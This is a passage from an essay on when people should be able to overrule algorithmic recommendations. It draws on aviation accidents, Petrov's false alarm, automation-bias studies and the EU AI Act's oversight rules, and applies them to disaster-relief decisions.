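*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* describes judges facing the opposite pressure. Those up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. In the laboratory, where participants have no career to protect, advice seems to matter less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which people changed only 7 percent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice.

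The number of overrides an agency counts therefore depends partly on how afraid coordinators are to object. If they object only when they are certain, their objections will look very accurate, and the agency won't see the ones they kept to themselves.

### A collision, a false alarm and a faulty sensor

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller handling two workstations alone told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system on their plane issued an instruction to climb, while the matching system on the cargo plane issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller, the cargo crew followed their system, and the planes collided while both were descending. All 71 people on board the two planes died.

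The rules at the time were unclear about which instruction took priority. International rules now require pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system even if a controller says otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the plane.

This was a good case for putting the machine first. Everyone wanted to avoid a collision, there were only seconds to act, and the two systems had coordinated their instructions, which the controller didn't know. The instructions also worked only if both crews followed them. If each crew decides for itself whether to trust the machine, both may climb. But the rule still leaves the pilot flying the plane, and she can refuse an instruction that would send it into a mountain.

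Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre in September 1983 when the satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches either. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missiles.

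A system can have an excellent record and still be wrong almost every time it warns of a very rare event. Suppose an attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false warning on one night in 1,000. It is right on 99.9 percent of nights, but only about one warning in 100 is real. Petrov had a reason to doubt the particular warning he received, and believing a false one could have led to nuclear war. Ignoring a real one would also have been a grave mistake, and he said afterwards that he hadn't been sure. His story is famous because he was right, so we can't tell from it how often other officers in his position would be right.

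On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and software called MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots pulled it back up, the software pushed it down again a few seconds later. Both planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

In principle, the pilots could overrule the software by switching off the motor that adjusted the tail. A different crew had done this on the Indonesian plane the day before it crashed, and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the next day's crew had to work out what was happening amid a series of warnings. The Ethiopian crew did use the switches, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't then move the tail by hand.

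The software relied on one sensor even though the plane had a second, which was giving a different reading. Boeing's redesigned version compares the two, acts only once each time the reading rises too high, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column. An override does little good if the person at the controls doesn't know about it or can't use it in time.

### Overseers who don't check

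People can also fail to override a machine even when they have the time and information to do so. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had people monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to alert people to a problem, they were more likely to miss it than people without the aid. Some also followed the aid's mistaken instructions when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, showed that it was wrong. In a follow-up, people made fewer of these errors if they had to account for their overall performance or accuracy.

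*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that officials may "rubber stamp" a decision because they lack "the time, context or skills" to do better. It adds that some may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility, which fits Albright's explanation of what happened in Kentucky.

But automation bias isn't universal. A technical fault at a child-welfare hotline caused software to show staff some wrong risk scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, apparently because they used other information they had about the families. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, concludes from earlier research that people's response to algorithms depends heavily on context. It examines whether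 different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. A relief agency could run a similar test in training by showing coordinators the same practice flood with different rankings. If their decisions always follow the ranking, their approval adds little protection.

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks governments rely too readily on human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and others demand that oversight be "meaningful". Green argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy and often override it in the wrong cases. He also thinks the policies do harm, because a government can use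 the promise of oversight to justify a faulty system and then blame the overseer when the system fails.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that case before the agency could adopt the system. Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. The evidence from the hotline suggests that some agencies could meet it, particularly if their staff have good information of their own. But a small relief agency might have too few cases to show that its oversight works, and Green's test could leave it without a useful forecasting tool. It could start with a drill, like the one in Seattle where an official spotted the missing Costco.

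*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists ways to make oversight more than a formality. Officials can record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. The agency can show them a range instead of a single number, give them enough time, train them on cases where the machine's answer is known to be wrong, and audit some of the decisions where they agreed with it. It can also require a written reason whether they agree or disagree, because asking for one only when they override the machine makes agreement the easy choice. These measures take time that a coordinator with a truck waiting may not have, so an agency would have to choose which cases are worth the delay.

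### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

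Xu reads Article 14 as requiring that a human always make the decision. That seems too strong, since the article requires that people be able to intervene and doesn't say that someone must approve every output. But an agency that never let its staff override a high-risk system would have trouble complying.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch or prioritize police, firefighters and medical aid, or triage emergency patients. It also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A program that ranks two places for a delivery of water doesn't clearly belong in either group. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* raises a related question about how the Act's broad description of essential services relates to the specific entries that trigger the rules. The European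 Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation, so official guidance on the boundaries is not yet final.

A simple program may not count as AI under the Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. That would probably exclude a calculation like Robodebt's. A coordinator's route planner might be excluded for a similar reason, even though its routes can determine who waits longest for water.

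The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says those for Annex III systems will now apply from 2 December 2027. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), mostly exempts systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly. But it requires high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A triage system that a public hospital installs next spring could therefore run for more than three years before Article 14 applies to it.

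Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for public bodies, because a government can pass such a law.

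An agency can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone merely sign off on a machine's decision. European data protection authorities say the person must have the authority and competence to change it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. But Article 22 protects individuals whose personal data a system processes, so it may not help a village that a program ranks only by headcount and hours without water.

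### When a machine's decision could be binding

Six conditions would make a binding machine decision easier to defend: people agree on the aim; the agency has measured the machine's performance, including on cases where people object; the person on the spot knows little that the machine doesn't; there is no time to deliberate; someone can reverse the decision if it proves wrong; and someone reviews it afterwards.

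Only the condition about private information comes directly from a source, Xu's model. The others are inferences. The need to measure performance on disputed cases follows from the override calculation, and an agreed aim is needed because accuracy can't settle a dispute about values. Überlingen suggests the condition about time. The conditions about reversibility and later review follow from the welfare cases, where people had to live for a long time with mistakes that others had already noticed.

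The conditions for deferring to a machine aren't equally important. An agreed aim, a good record and little private information seem necessary in nearly every case. Lack of time strengthens the case for deferring, since waiting for a person risks harm, and less proof is needed when a decision can be reversed. A collision-avoidance instruction can't be taken back once the planes have passed, but the rule to follow it is still sound because hesitation is so dangerous.

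| Condition | Supply routing | Triage | Evacuation orders | Calling off a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed aim | On roads, but not on who comes first | Partly | Mostly, but not on how many false alarms to accept | No |
| Measured performance | Possible for roads | Possible for some injuries | Difficult where floods are rare | Very difficult |
| Little private information | No, drivers see the roads | No, medics see the patients | Sometimes | No |
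| No time to deliberate | Rarely | Often | Only in the fastest disasters | Rarely |
| Reversible | Often, until the truck is far away | Sometimes | Mostly | Rarely |
| Later review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

For supply routing, an agency could reasonably stop coordinators from changing roads on a hunch once it had shown that their hunches delayed deliveries. It should still let a driver turn back at a broken bridge. Whether a coordinator may change the order of deliveries depends on who set k. If a relief board with the authority to set k has done so, she shouldn't replace it with her own figure in the middle of a flood, but she is bound by the board's decision, which the machine only applies. She must still be able to correct a headcount or report a contaminated well. If nobody with authority has set k, she isn't bound by the ranking.

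Humans should be able to overrule the machine in triage, even though time is short, because a medic can see a patient turning grey before anyone enters it into a system. A machine could safely be allowed to require that someone re-examine a patient. But it shouldn't have the final say on who gets the last ventilator, where moving one patient up the list moves another down. Some people also think patients have a right to a human decision in such a case, and a better survival rate wouldn't fully answer that objection.

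Officials usually have hours to check the forecast and phone someone at the embankment before they order an evacuation. When there are only seconds, a machine may have to act alone. Japan's high-speed trains brake automatically when sensors detect an earthquake, and a needless stop does little harm compared with a derailment. A siren below a dam could work the same way if its sensors had a good record, and an official could sound the all-clear later. When there is time, an official should get a second opinion before canceling the system's warning.

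The case for making a machine's decision binding is weakest when the decision is to call off a rescue. If the search stops, nobody may ever learn whether someone was still alive, so the agency can't easily discover that the machine stops too early. Rescuers may have heard tapping that no sensor recorded. People also disagree about how much risk rescuers should take for a small chance of saving someone. There is usually time for a person to decide and tell the family. A machine can still help by estimating how long someone could survive.

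An order to leave a building that is about to collapse should take effect at once. If sensors detect the walls moving, the crew should get out even if the commander wants another minute. She can send them back in when the building is stable, and she still decides when to end the search.
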